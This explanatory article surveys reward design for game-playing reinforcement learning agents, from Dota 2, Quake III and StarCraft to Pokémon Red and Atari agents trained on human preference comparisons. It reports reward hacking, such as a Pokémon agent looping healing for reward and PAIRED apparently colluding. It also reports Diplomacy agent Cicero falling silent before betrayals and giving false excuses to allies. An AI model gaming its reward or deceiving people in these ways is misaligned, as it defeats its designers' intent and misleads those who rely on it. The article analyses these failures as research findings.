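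Learning took much more experience than with the full reward table. It's unclear whether longer training would have closed the gap, because nobody ran the experiment at full scale. The result suggests that the intermediate rewards mainly saved time, and that in Dota 2 a reward for winning alone is not hopeless if the agent plays enough games and gives enough weight to distant rewards.

A bug revealed that an agent could win more often without earning more reward from the table. While investigating a failed change to the network, a team member set 128 of its learned parameters to zero. The altered agent won about 55 percent of its games against the original. Its total reward was about the same as the original's, which the researchers think is why training had never found the improvement.

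### Reward weights that evolve in Quake III

OpenAI's designers had to decide how much reward a tower or a death was worth. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used a second learning process to make that decision. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. A player captures a flag by carrying it from the enemy base to their own, and can tag opponents to send them back to the opponents' base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

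In Quake III, agents that played against themselves and were rewarded only for the result learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute this to the reward being rare and late. Discounting probably made it worse. A game lasts 4,500 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, the reward was discounted to about 1 percent of its value half a minute before the end and to almost nothing at the start. Comparing this result with OpenAI's more successful experiment is therefore not a fair test of the two games.

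The researchers gave each agent its own table of weights for 13 events, including bad ones such as being tagged, instead of using Quake's own points as the reward. Those points give a player 6 for capturing a flag, 1 for picking one up, 2 for tagging an opponent who has the flag and 1 for tagging one who doesn't. The researchers trained 30 agents at once, in two loops.

In the inner loop, each agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise

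Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ)

where ρₜ is the event at step t and w(ρₜ) is the agent's weight for it. In the outer loop, the goal is to find weights that lead to wins. The training system regularly compares two agents by their Elo ratings, a measure of skill borrowed from chess, and estimates which would win if a team of two copies of one played a team of two copies of the other. An agent that falls too far behind copies the stronger agent's network, weights and training settings. Each copied weight then has a 5 percent chance of changing by 20 percent up or down. The agent plays 1,000 games before it can change again. This procedure is *population-based training*.

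Suppose one agent's reward weights favour tagging and another's favour captures. The first might collect far more reward under its own weights but lose most of its matches. The outer loop counts only match results, so the second agent's weights would replace the first's.

Jaderberg and colleagues still chose the 13 events and started each weight with the sign they thought right, positive for capturing a flag and negative for being tagged. Changes of 20 percent can't flip a weight's sign, so evolution could only adjust how much each event mattered.

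The reward weights could also change as the agents improved, whereas fixed weights would have had to suit both beginners and experts. Early in training, the agents had a large weight for picking up the enemy's flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for enemy captures doubled. The agents also spent more time defending their base towards the end.

The clearest figures for the benefit come from a test without opponents, in which two agents fetched as many flags as they could on unfamiliar maps. None of the agents in this comparison had trained on the test:

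| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake's points | 9 |
| Population with Quake's points | 14 |
| Population with evolved weights | 23 |
| Population with evolved weights and a two-speed memory | 37 |

Evolved weights raised the number of flags from 14 to 23. Adding a network that processed events at two speeds raised it by another 14, so the network's design mattered as well as the reward. The test measures navigation and teamwork, not how much the weights improved an agent's chance of winning a real match.

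The full agents were stronger than good human players in real matches. On average, a team of two people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. The agents were faster and more accurate, hitting with 80 percent of their attempted tags, compared with 48 percent for people. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level, they still won more often than people.

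Evolving a reward takes a lot of computing, as each of the 30 agents played about 450,000 games. Jaderberg and colleagues warn that the outer loop is greedy. It keeps the reward weights that win now, so it can discard ones that would have led to a better strategy later.

### AlphaStar starts from human games

The small battles in which agents farmed shields came from StarCraft II, but the full game is a much larger problem. A player has to gather resources, construct buildings, choose an army and fight. An agent that starts with random actions is unlikely to play even the opening sensibly, let alone find a good long-term plan.

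DeepMind first trained its StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, to copy human games. DeepMind (2019) reports that after this training alone, the network beat the game's built-in "Elite" AI, roughly equal to a mid-ranked player, in 95 percent of games. Reinforcement learning then started from that network, so even its first games ended in wins and losses it could learn from.

The main reward was still the result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. An agent that starts from human play can lose its variety in training, because one strategy that works for the moment can replace all the others. DeepMind therefore gave the agent a strategy taken from a human game and extra rewards, called *pseudo-rewards*, for following it.

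One pseudo-reward compared the agent's *build order*, the sequence in which it made its first buildings and units, with the human player's. It used edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. If the person built A, B, C and D and the agent built A, C and D, the distance is 1, because adding B makes the lists identical. Another pseudo-reward compared which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. An agent can't collect these rewards forever, because the best it can do is match the human game exactly. But it may follow a plan that doesn't suit the opponent, so each pseudo-reward was active only some of the time.

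In DeepMind's ablations of AlphaStar, which removed one part of the method at a time, agents trained without human data were far weaker. Starting from imitation helped, and giving the agents human strategies to follow helped further. OpenAI's designers put their knowledge of Dota 2 into a table of rewards and into scripts for tasks such as buying items. AlphaStar got similar knowledge from recordings of human games, which only works for a game that many people already play well.

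The final agent reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of StarCraft's races. It ranked above 99.8 percent of officially ranked players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls the agent the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game. OpenAI Five had earlier beaten a world champion team, but in a restricted version of Dota 2.

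### What self-play contributes

In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent is about as strong as it is and improves as it does. A beginner that beats a champion once in 1,000 games gets almost no useful information from the results. Against an equal opponent, it wins about half the time, so it can learn which choices led to wins.

Jaderberg and colleagues wanted the same benefit from a population of agents, so they paired agents of similar skill. If an agent was expected to beat an opponent five times out of six, it was only about 14 percent as likely to face that opponent as one of equal skill.

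In self-play, the result still comes only at the end of the game. The Quake agents had evenly matched opponents and still learned nothing when rewarded only for winning. Self-play doesn't guarantee steady progress either, because an agent can learn to beat its latest version and forget how to beat an older one. To prevent this, OpenAI Five played 20 percent of its games against past versions of itself, and AlphaStar trained in a league where some agents looked for weaknesses in others.

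An agent wins about half its games against itself however good it is, so its win rate in those games doesn't measure its progress. OpenAI had to test its agents against a fixed set of 83 opponents instead.

Agents can keep some weaknesses because no opponent in training exploits them. Two professional games testers practised against a pair of Quake agents on one map. After six hours they could win consistently by studying the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. When the map changed each time, they won only 25 percent of games.

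Self-play can also leave parts of a game unexplored. Dota 2 contains a powerful monster, Roshan, which killed the agents whenever they approached it early in training. By the time they were strong enough to fight it, they had learned to stay away. OpenAI kept the reward for beating Roshan the same but gave it a random amount of health in each training game, so that even weak agents sometimes won and got the reward.

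These methods work best when one side's gain is the other's loss. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. Dharna and colleagues describe experiments in which agents that learned independently always betrayed each other. Agents that considered how their actions would affect the other's learning found a cooperative strategy.

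Rewards based on a comparison between agents can also lead to collusion. In a system called PAIRED (2020), one program designs tasks that should be easy for one agent and hard for another, and it shares its reward with the first agent. When researchers tried it on a simulated robot, the program seemed to tell the agents apart. It made the task easier for its partner and pushed harder against the other. The gap in their scores grew, as the reward required, but the training didn't work. Dharna and colleagues note that the researchers never fully established how the program distinguished the agents.

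### Winning fairly in Gran Turismo

How a player wins sometimes matters too. In motor racing, a driver can gain a place by pushing another car off the track, but other drivers and race officials won't accept it. The rules of fair driving are also hard to write down, because blame for a collision is often a matter of judgement.

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman et al., 2022) describes the reward used to train Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's racing agent for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. The agent was rewarded for progress along the track and for overtaking. It was penalised for leaving the track and hitting walls, and separately for colliding with other cars.

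A collision penalty must be large enough to outweigh what a driver gains by colliding. Suppose a driver in second place has a 40 percent chance of winning if it takes the last corner cleanly and a 70 percent chance if it bumps the leader. If winning is worth 1 point and nothing else counts, the bump gains 0.3 points on average, so adding a penalty of more than 0.3 points makes clean driving better.

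Now suppose the penalty is 2 points for any contact, whoever caused it. Driving side by side through a corner with a 20 percent risk of contact costs 0.4 points on average. The agent should give way, even if holding its position would raise its chance of winning by 30 percentage points. Raising the penalty therefore turns a dangerous driver into a timid one that others can bully.

Sophy's team lost on points to four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers in July 2021 and beat them in a rematch that October. Wurman and colleagues had improved several parts of the system in between, so the rematch doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward.

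A similar problem arose in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Meta's agent Cicero (2022) negotiated in ordinary language. Lying can help players win a single exchange, but it makes others less likely to trust them later, so Meta tied Cicero's messages to its plans. Meta also added a filter that rejected messages that would put Cicero at a disadvantage.

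Markus Zijlstra, an expert player involved in the project, told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero stopped replying when it planned to betray someone, because every honest message would have given the plan away and the filter rejected them all. When it had only annoyed an ally it still needed, it would often apologise on the next turn and claim that it hadn't seen the ally's message in time. Players often accepted the excuse, at least the first time. The excuse was false, but the designers had required Cicero to be honest only about its plans.

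## Pokémon Red: building a reward by hand, part by part

A match of Dota 2 ends with a winner within about an hour. But Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game for the Game Boy, has no score. The average person takes 25 hours to finish it, according to *The Environment*, part of a 2025 write-up by David Rubinstein and colleagues. The player walks around a large map, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them in turn-based battles. To finish, the player has to beat eight gym leaders, find the items that open up new areas, and then defeat the game's champion. An agent rewarded only for finishing would almost certainly never receive a reward, so designers have had to build one out of smaller achievements.

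### A reward for new screens

Peter Whidden, whose 2023 video of an agent playing Pokémon Red attracted millions of viewers, began by rewarding the agent for seeing something new. In an account that Dharna and colleagues quote, he describes a program that kept shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen. At each step, if the current screen wasn't similar enough to any stored copy, the program rewarded the agent and stored that screen too.

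This got the agent out of its starting room quickly. Once outdoors, it stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and people walked around. Every new combination of these movements counted as a new screen, which is a version of the noisy-TV problem.

The number of possible screens grows quickly. If the water and the flowers each have four animation frames, and two people can each stand in 20 places, the agent can see 4 × 4 × 20 × 20 = 6,400 different screens without taking a step.

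Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. Suppose the animations change up to 60 pixels out of 1,000 and a new street changes 300. A threshold of 5 pixels would reward the agent for watching animated flowers, while a threshold of 100 would reward it only for going somewhere new. A threshold of 400 would be too high, because even the new street would earn nothing.

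Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent got stuck only because it worked from raw pixels in a game with random animation. They suggest that a more abstract description of the screen might not solve the problem, since the agent could look for endless novelty in that description instead.

### Four rewards for the first fifth of the game

Whidden later worked with other researchers on a fuller reward. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO to play roughly the first 20 percent of the game, to the end of Cerulean City, which has the second gym. Their reward is the sum of four parts.

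**Events.** The agent earns 2 points for each completed event, such as beating a trainer or taking a step in the story.

**Navigation.** The agent earns 0.005 points for each map coordinate it visits for the first time in an episode, so one event is worth as much as 400 new coordinates. Watching flowers earns nothing, because the agent's coordinates don't change.

**Healing.** Each Pokémon has hit points, which it loses in battle. When the agent's Pokémon regain some, it earns

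R_heal = 2.5 × Σ (HP after − HP before) / maximum HP

where the sum runs over the party of up to six Pokémon. Restoring one Pokémon from 10 hit points to its maximum of 40 earns 2.5 × 30/40, or 1.875 points, nearly as much as an event.

**Levels.** Pokémon gain levels by winning battles. If L is the sum of the levels in the party, the formula is

R_lvl = 0.5 × min(L, (L − 22)/4 + 22)

With L = 16, the smaller of the two terms is 16, so the formula gives 8 points. With L = 30, the second term is smaller, at 24, so it gives 12 points instead of 15. Each level is worth 0.5 points up to a total of 22 and 0.125 points after that. Pleines and colleagues chose 22 as a reasonable total for facing the second gym leader, Misty, and wanted the agent to have less reason to keep fighting weak wild Pokémon beyond it. The agent presumably receives only the increase in this amount, since 8 points at every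 step would far outweigh the other rewards.

The agent sees the last three screens in greyscale, a small map of where it has been, its Pokémon's hit points and levels, and a list of completed events. It presses one of seven buttons every 24 frames, or about 2.5 times a second. An episode starts with a budget of 10,240 steps, a little over an hour of play, and each completed event adds 2,048 more.

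### Why the agent starts after the parcel

Early in the game, the player must collect a parcel in the second town and carry it back to the first. Pleines and colleagues started most of their agents after this delivery because the opening objectives require backtracking and the later ones need little or none. Their navigation reward is given only for new coordinates, so an agent retracing its path earns nothing for it until it completes the event at the end.

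One of their experiments started at the beginning of the game, with the parcel still to deliver. These agents beat the first gym leader, Brock, in 79 percent of test episodes, and in 97 percent when the researchers removed the healing reward. Players can't reach Brock without delivering the parcel, so the agents had usually learned to go back and deliver it. The later start shortened the task but doesn't seem to have been essential.

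### Removing one reward at a time

Pleines and colleagues ran ablations on their rewards, training five agents from different random seeds in each condition. At 25 points during training, they tested each agent on 30 episodes. They also collected 30 playthroughs by skilled human players.

The table shows the main results as percentages of episodes. The agents had Squirtle, a water Pokémon with an advantage against Brock, unless the table lists another Pokémon.

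| Player | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Finished Bill's quest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All four rewards | 99 | 85 | 27 | 11 |
| No level reward | 95 | 79 | 31 | 32 |
| No healing reward | 99 | 91 | 7 | 0 |
| Ten times the navigation reward | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No navigation reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bulbasaur, all four rewards | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
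| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97 | 26 | 0 | 0 |

Without the navigation reward, the agent reached none of the milestones. It visited 35 coordinates on average and stayed close to its starting point. The nearest event was too far away to find by pressing buttons at random.

With ten times the navigation reward, the agent explored almost exclusively and avoided battles and menus because they used up steps. A rough calculation with the discount factor Pleines and colleagues used, 0.997, shows why. Walking over new ground at every step forever is worth 0.005/0.003, or about 1.7 points, at the normal rate and about 16.7 at ten times the rate. A 50-step battle that ends in a completed event is worth 1.72 points when it begins, but it delays exploration, which loses the agent 0.23 points at the normal rate and 2.3 at the higher one. Fighting is therefore worthwhile only at the normal rate.

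The agent with the larger exploration reward visited fewer places, 3,284 coordinates on average against 4,275. It rarely got past Brock, and it had less time to explore because completing events extends the episode and it completed fewer of them.

The agents without a level reward completed the most milestones, averaging 4.6 out of seven, compared with 4.2 for those with all four rewards. Pleines and colleagues suggest that the agents without a level reward could concentrate on events, most of which are battles that raise levels anyway. The evidence for any benefit is weak, because the standard deviation for these agents was 0.7 milestones, larger than the difference, and the researchers picked the best moment in training for each condition. They also acknowledge that training was unstable. The results for the navigation reward are much clearer, since every run without it failed.

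Some failures had little to do with the reward weights. In Bill's quest, the agent has to do three things in a fixed order inside one house, and leaving the house resets the sequence. In a version with faster text and no battle animations, 71 percent of agents visited the house but only 19 percent completed the quest. Agents whose network could remember earlier steps reached Cerulean City in only 49 percent of episodes, but completed the quest in 48 percent.

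### Healing in an endless battle

Bulbasaur, a grass Pokémon, reached the cave of Mt. Moon in 94 percent of episodes but never came out at Cerulean City. The agent had found a way to collect the healing reward inside the cave. Bulbasaur can use Leech Seed, which drains the opponent's hit points on each turn and gives them to Bulbasaur. The wild Zubats in the cave have a similar attack, Leech Life, which transfers hit points from Bulbasaur to Zubat. The two can pass hit points back and forth for a very long time, and the agent earns a reward whenever Bulbasaur's go up. Like the StarCraft reward for damage, the formula subtracts nothing for losses.

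If Bulbasaur has 40 hit points and regains 4 each turn, the agent earns 0.25 points per turn. At 15 button presses per turn, the discounted value of continuing forever is about 5.4 points, more than three times the value of walking over new ground at every step. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center, where healing is free, and earned another reward. The agent healed about 399 times per episode on average, compared with 13 for Squirtle and 23 for human players.

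The problem also occurred with Pokémon other than Bulbasaur. In three other conditions, at least one of the five runs produced an agent that fought wild Pokémon near its home town and then went to the player's mother, who also heals Pokémon. Charmander, a fire Pokémon, beat Brock in 69 percent of episodes with the healing reward and 94 percent without it.

Removing the healing reward caused its own problem. If all of a player's Pokémon faint, the player returns to the last Pokémon Center they visited, or home if they haven't visited one. Agents without a healing reward almost never used the Centers, so they lost all their Pokémon about nine or ten times per episode and had to walk back from the first town each time. With Squirtle, the share of agents that beat Misty fell from 27 to 7 percent.

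### Choosing the closest Pokémon

The agents that started from the beginning of the game could choose their own Pokémon, and they consistently chose Charmander, although Squirtle is much better against Brock. Picking any of the three immediately earned an event reward and a level reward, and Charmander was one step closer than Squirtle and two steps closer than Bulbasaur. Pleines and colleagues attribute the choice to discounting, which makes a reward worth more the sooner it is received.

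The starting Pokémon are at level 5, so the two rewards come to 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 points. Waiting one more step for Squirtle reduces their value by 0.3 percent, or 0.0135 points. Beating Brock takes more than 3,000 steps, and at a discount factor of 0.997, a reward of 2 points that far away is worth about 0.00024. Even if Squirtle turned a certain defeat by Brock into a certain win, the agent would lose more than 50 times as much from the extra step as it would gain from the win.

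At a discount factor of 0.9995, the same win would be worth 0.45 points and the extra step would subtract about 0.002. The researchers tried 0.9995 while tuning but settled on 0.997. A long horizon can favour the right choice in principle and still make learning worse, because the value of each button press then depends on thousands of later events.

No version of the reward got an agent to the third gym. A small tree blocks the way. To clear it, the player has to find a Pokémon that can learn the move Cut, obtain the item that teaches it, use the item through a menu, and then use the move in front of the tree. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of this. Pleines and colleagues think the agent would need another reward for these steps, and warn that every addition risks another exploit.

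### Penalties for pacing and button-mashing

Other designers had trouble with much shorter tasks. Mudireddy and Patibandla (*PokeRL*, 2026) trained PPO agents separately to leave the player's house, reach the tall grass outside the first town, and win the first battle against a rival. Their early agents paced between two squares, pressed the A button repeatedly, opened menus needlessly and revisited the same places, and one learned to save the game. Some also spun on the spot because the game needs one press to turn and another to walk, but the software had treated a single press as a step.

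They stopped the spinning by changing the software to send both presses together. Their reward gives 1 point for moving to a new square, 0.5 for a first visit to a position, 10 for a new map and 20 for entering tall grass. It also gives 0.2 points for each unit of distance moved, so 100 steps of pacing earn as much from that part alone as entering tall grass.

Mudireddy and Patibandla kept the reward for movement and added penalties. An agent loses points if it visits a square more than three times, repeats a short sequence of button presses, or keeps returning to the same small area. It loses 0.1 points for pressing one button more than three times in a row, and a further 0.2 for more than five. Larger penalties had made training collapse because they outweighed the positive rewards. The designers also removed the Start and Select buttons.

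In samples of 1,000 episodes, the share containing loops fell from 41.2 to 4.7 percent. But the researchers identified loops largely by the same repeated visits and button patterns that they penalised, so the drop is less impressive than it looks. They don't compare how often agents completed the tasks with and without the penalties. After training, agents left the house in about 65 percent of episodes, reached the grass in about 60 percent and won the battle in about half.

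Adding a map of visited squares to the agent's input also helped, raising the number of different positions per episode from 34 to 48. A reward for new places is hard to learn from if the agent can't tell which places are new.

### Finishing the game with scripts

Rubinstein, who had worked with Pleines and Whidden, and his own colleagues set out to train an agent to play the whole game. In *Show HN* (2025), their announcement on a discussion site, they reported that it could finish the game. According to *RL Algorithm and Policy*, the network has only about 5 million parameters. It receives the screen, a map of visited places and a list of completed events, and its memory can reach back at most about 1,000 steps.

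The agent had considerable help from scripts. According to *The Environment*, they give the player infinite money, throw away unnecessary items when the bag is full, and solve the boulder-pushing puzzles. They also teach a Pokémon to swim and use that ability for the agent. Rubinstein and colleagues had winning runs with each script removed on its own, but had not achieved a stable run without any scripts.

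They again started after the parcel delivery, but with Bulbasaur or Charmander, which can both learn Cut. Squirtle is the best choice for the first fifth of the game, but it can't learn Cut, so the agent would have had to catch another Pokémon that could. At first, scripts taught and used Cut, but the designers later removed them and left the agent to do both.

The designers treated the whole game as one episode. Under exploration rewards, an agent that has visited a town has less reason to go back, though the later game often requires it to. The software therefore clears its records of the places, people and signs the agent has seen from time to time, without restarting the game. The records' names in the code suggest that the software uses them to calculate the exploration rewards. If so, clearing them gives the agent a reason to revisit old places, because it could earn the same rewards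 again, but only once after each clearing.

Battles needed little attention. *Pokémon Battling* says that the designers didn't teach the agent to fight well and only made sure it could gain levels. A player who keeps retrying and levelling up will eventually win almost every battle by strength alone.

One reader of the announcement objected that the reward "smuggles in" knowledge of the game, particularly for the missions against the criminal gang Team Rocket and for the Safari Zone area. The objection has some merit and resembles the one made to Go-Explore's use of rooms and keys in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent shows that a small network can finish the game when designers mark out much of the route, but it is weaker evidence that an agent could find the route itself.

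### Thirty designers and a thirsty agent

Reward designers commonly try a reward, watch the agent and change the numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92 percent had designed their most recent reward this way. They then tested the practice on a task small enough to check.

An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. On each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues generated thousands of such rewards and threw out those that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196.

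They trained ten Q-learning agents with each reward and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, and ranked the rewards again. The rankings hardly agreed. Between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, a reward that beat another at 0.99 had about a 53 or 54 percent chance of beating it at 0.8 too.

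Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Among 107 rewards written by people, the correlation between results with PPO and results with a version of DQN was −0.04. With one reward, the DQN agents spent 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, but agents trained with A2C, a relative of PPO, spent only 107. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a model that does well on its training data and badly elsewhere. A reward overfits if it works better than another with the algorithm and settings used to choose it, but worse across a wider range of them.

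In the second part of the study, 30 people had an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They included doctoral students and advanced undergraduates, so calling them "experts" is a little generous, but all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. They tried about four rewards each. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that was correct at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had overfitted it, meaning that they had discarded a reward that did substantially better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly lenient test for overfitting.

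53 percent submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one arrangement of food and water. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the order of preference looks sensible.

A rough calculation shows how this happens when food and water are nine steps apart. The agent earns 0.3 points a step walking to the food, then 1 point a step while it eats for about ten steps. It then becomes thirsty and loses 1 point a step walking back to the water. The round trip earns 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 points in 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step. Staying at the water earns up to 0.3 a step, and would still average 0.17 if the agent were thirsty one step in ten.

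Most participants had rated how good each situation was, without working out how much reward the agent would collect over time. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up. The healing reward in Pokémon has the same flaw, because a healthier Pokémon is better at any moment, but an agent can collect the reward hundreds of times by healing repeatedly.

Almost all the participants also added rewards for intermediate steps, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the true score. That option isn't available in Pokémon, where a reward for finishing the game would be far too sparse.

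Booth and colleagues recommend defining a task's reward twice, once to measure success and once to help the agent learn. Pleines and colleagues do something close to this by judging their agents on milestones rather than total reward. But they tested their reward only with PPO and one discount factor, so the ranking in their ablations may not hold in other conditions. Their comparison of agents with and without memory could also underestimate what memory adds if the reward and settings suited the simpler network.

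The grid study covers one small task and lowers the discount factor drastically, from 0.99 to 0.8, so its correlations may exaggerate how much Pokémon rankings would shift between, say, 0.997 and 0.999. The healing exploit is unlikely to be limited to one setting, because it follows from the formula and appeared with different Pokémon and networks. The apparent benefit of removing the level reward is much less certain. Repeating the ablations with another algorithm would help settle this, but each training run took Pleines and colleagues about 36 hours. Their 65 runs without memory would take about 98 days on one machine, and testing the agents would take about as long again.

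## Atari without the score: learning the reward from human judgements

The designers of the Pokémon Red agents had to assign a reward value to every event, new square and recovered hit point, and the agents exploited some of those values. Another approach is to have people watch an agent play and judge its behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried this on seven Atari games without giving the agent the score.

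Christiano and colleagues used a few hours of human judgements to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good a piece of play is. The reward model then supplied a reward at every step. Without it, a person would have had to watch and rate all 50 million steps of training, which is about 930 hours of play at 15 steps a second.

### From two clips to a reward

The method repeats four steps:

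1. The agent plays, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more reward from the reward model.
2. The software takes two clips from the agent's play, each 25 steps or 1.7 seconds long. A person picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers that they can't tell.
3. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions agree better with people's choices.
4. The agent continues with the updated reward model. Its play changes, and people compare clips of the new play.

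On Atari, people first compared 500 pairs of clips of random play, so that the reward model had some training on the game before the agent began to learn from it.

The reward model outputs a number for each step, but people only choose between whole clips. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards in each clip and turn the two sums into a probability:

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

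Here σ¹ and σ² are the clips, ≻ means that the person prefers the clip on its left, and R₁ and R₂ are the sums of predicted rewards. If the sums are 3 and 1, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is e³/(e³ + e¹) = 20.09/22.80, or 0.88. If the sums are equal, the probability is 0.5. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. Elo ratings for chess players work in much the same way.

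Training then penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person picks the first clip in the example, the penalty is −ln 0.88, or 0.13. If the person picks the second, it is −ln 0.12, or 2.13, and training pushes the two sums closer together or reverses their order. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, and the software discards pairs that the person couldn't judge.

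People also make careless mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better. The method therefore assumes that 10 percent of answers are random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. A wrong click then adds at most −ln 0.05, or about 3, to the loss, however confident the reward model was.

One comparison doesn't show which of the 25 steps made a clip better. In Breakout, a person might prefer a clip in which the bat returns the ball and a brick breaks to one in which the bat misses. Either the return or the broken brick could explain the choice. A later pair might show two successful returns, only one of which breaks a brick, and the person's choice between them would help show whether the brick matters. With thousands of pairs, the network can learn to put most of the reward near the events that matter.

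Only the difference between the sums affects the probability, so sums of 103 and 101 also give 0.88. A reward with a constant added at every step would therefore fit the choices just as well. Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned reward to an average of zero and a fixed spread before the agent uses it.

### Seven games without a score

Contractors compared the clips. They played each game for five minutes, read a sentence or two about good and bad play, and then took three to five seconds to compare an average pair. They were told to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the agent had got into that situation.

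The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that the reward model couldn't read it. They also hid the end of each game from the agent. A game usually ends when the player does badly, so seeing it end would have revealed part of the goal.

Each game had one run with 5,500 human comparisons. These covered at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55 percent of the agent's experience. Other runs used a *synthetic oracle*, a program that always prefers the clip with more points. The oracle needs the game score, which the method is supposed to do without, but it lets researchers run many experiments without collecting human comparisons and lets them separate errors in people's choices from errors in learning.

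With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, the agents matched or came close to agents trained on the real score in Pong and Beam Rider. In Seaquest and Q\*bert they got near that level more slowly, and in Breakout and Space Invaders they improved a good deal without catching up. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of synthetic ones, and often did about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

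In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on the contractors' choices did better than the one trained on the real score, and about as well as DQN. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) describe the result as superhuman in *Learning through human feedback*. The learning algorithm did badly with the real score because an agent that steers at random rarely overtakes anyone. The contractors tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards passing a car, which acted as reward shaping.

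These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and the method was never meant to match the score on games that already have one.

### Keeping level with other cars

A better test is a goal that the score doesn't measure. Enduro gives points for overtaking, but Christiano and colleagues wanted an agent to drive alongside the other cars. The researchers made about 1,300 comparisons themselves. The agent learned to stay almost exactly level with moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

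Nobody had to write a formula for staying level with the other cars, which would have needed their positions and a rule for choosing which one to follow. But people still had to describe the goal in words, and a description can have gaps too. Under the written instructions for this task, having no cars nearby was also fine, so an agent could have satisfied them by finding an empty stretch of road, although the trained agent stayed with the traffic.

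Christiano and colleagues show this result in a video, but they don't repeat the experiment or measure how long the agent kept level. The video is good evidence that comparisons can convey this kind of goal, but not that they do so reliably.

### Adding demonstrations

People can compare only what an agent has already done. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that never gets near the key scores no points in any clip, so the synthetic oracle labels nearly every pair a tie. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, dealt with this by starting the agent's training with recordings of an expert game tester.

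The experiments used nine games, with three to nine recorded episodes of each. The agent was a version of DQN that first learns to imitate the recordings and keeps them in its memory throughout training. It then played on its own, and comparisons of clips of its play trained a reward model as before. In some runs, the software also added comparisons without human input, pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips from the recordings and marking the recorded clip as better.

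The table gives average scores for agents trained on 6,800 synthetic comparisons and these automatic ones. The agents in the last column had the same kind of recordings but learned from the real score.

| Game | Game tester | Learned reward | Real score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
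| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Combining recordings with comparisons beat pure imitation on every game except Private Eye, where the comparisons seriously hurt performance unless the software added its automatic comparisons. Without recordings, the agents made no progress in Private Eye or Montezuma's Revenge. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

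Ibarz and colleagues call their results in Pong and Enduro superhuman. The agents did beat the human tester, but the tester lost at Pong by an average of eight points. The recordings limited the agents' performance in Enduro. The automatic comparisons also limited it in Breakout, because they favoured a player who had never dug a tunnel behind the bricks.

Seaquest was the worst failure. The player steers a submarine that shoots fish and enemy submarines, collects divers, and has to surface before the air runs out. The agents never learned to surface, because the extra time they could spend shooting made up for the small penalty they received when a game ended.

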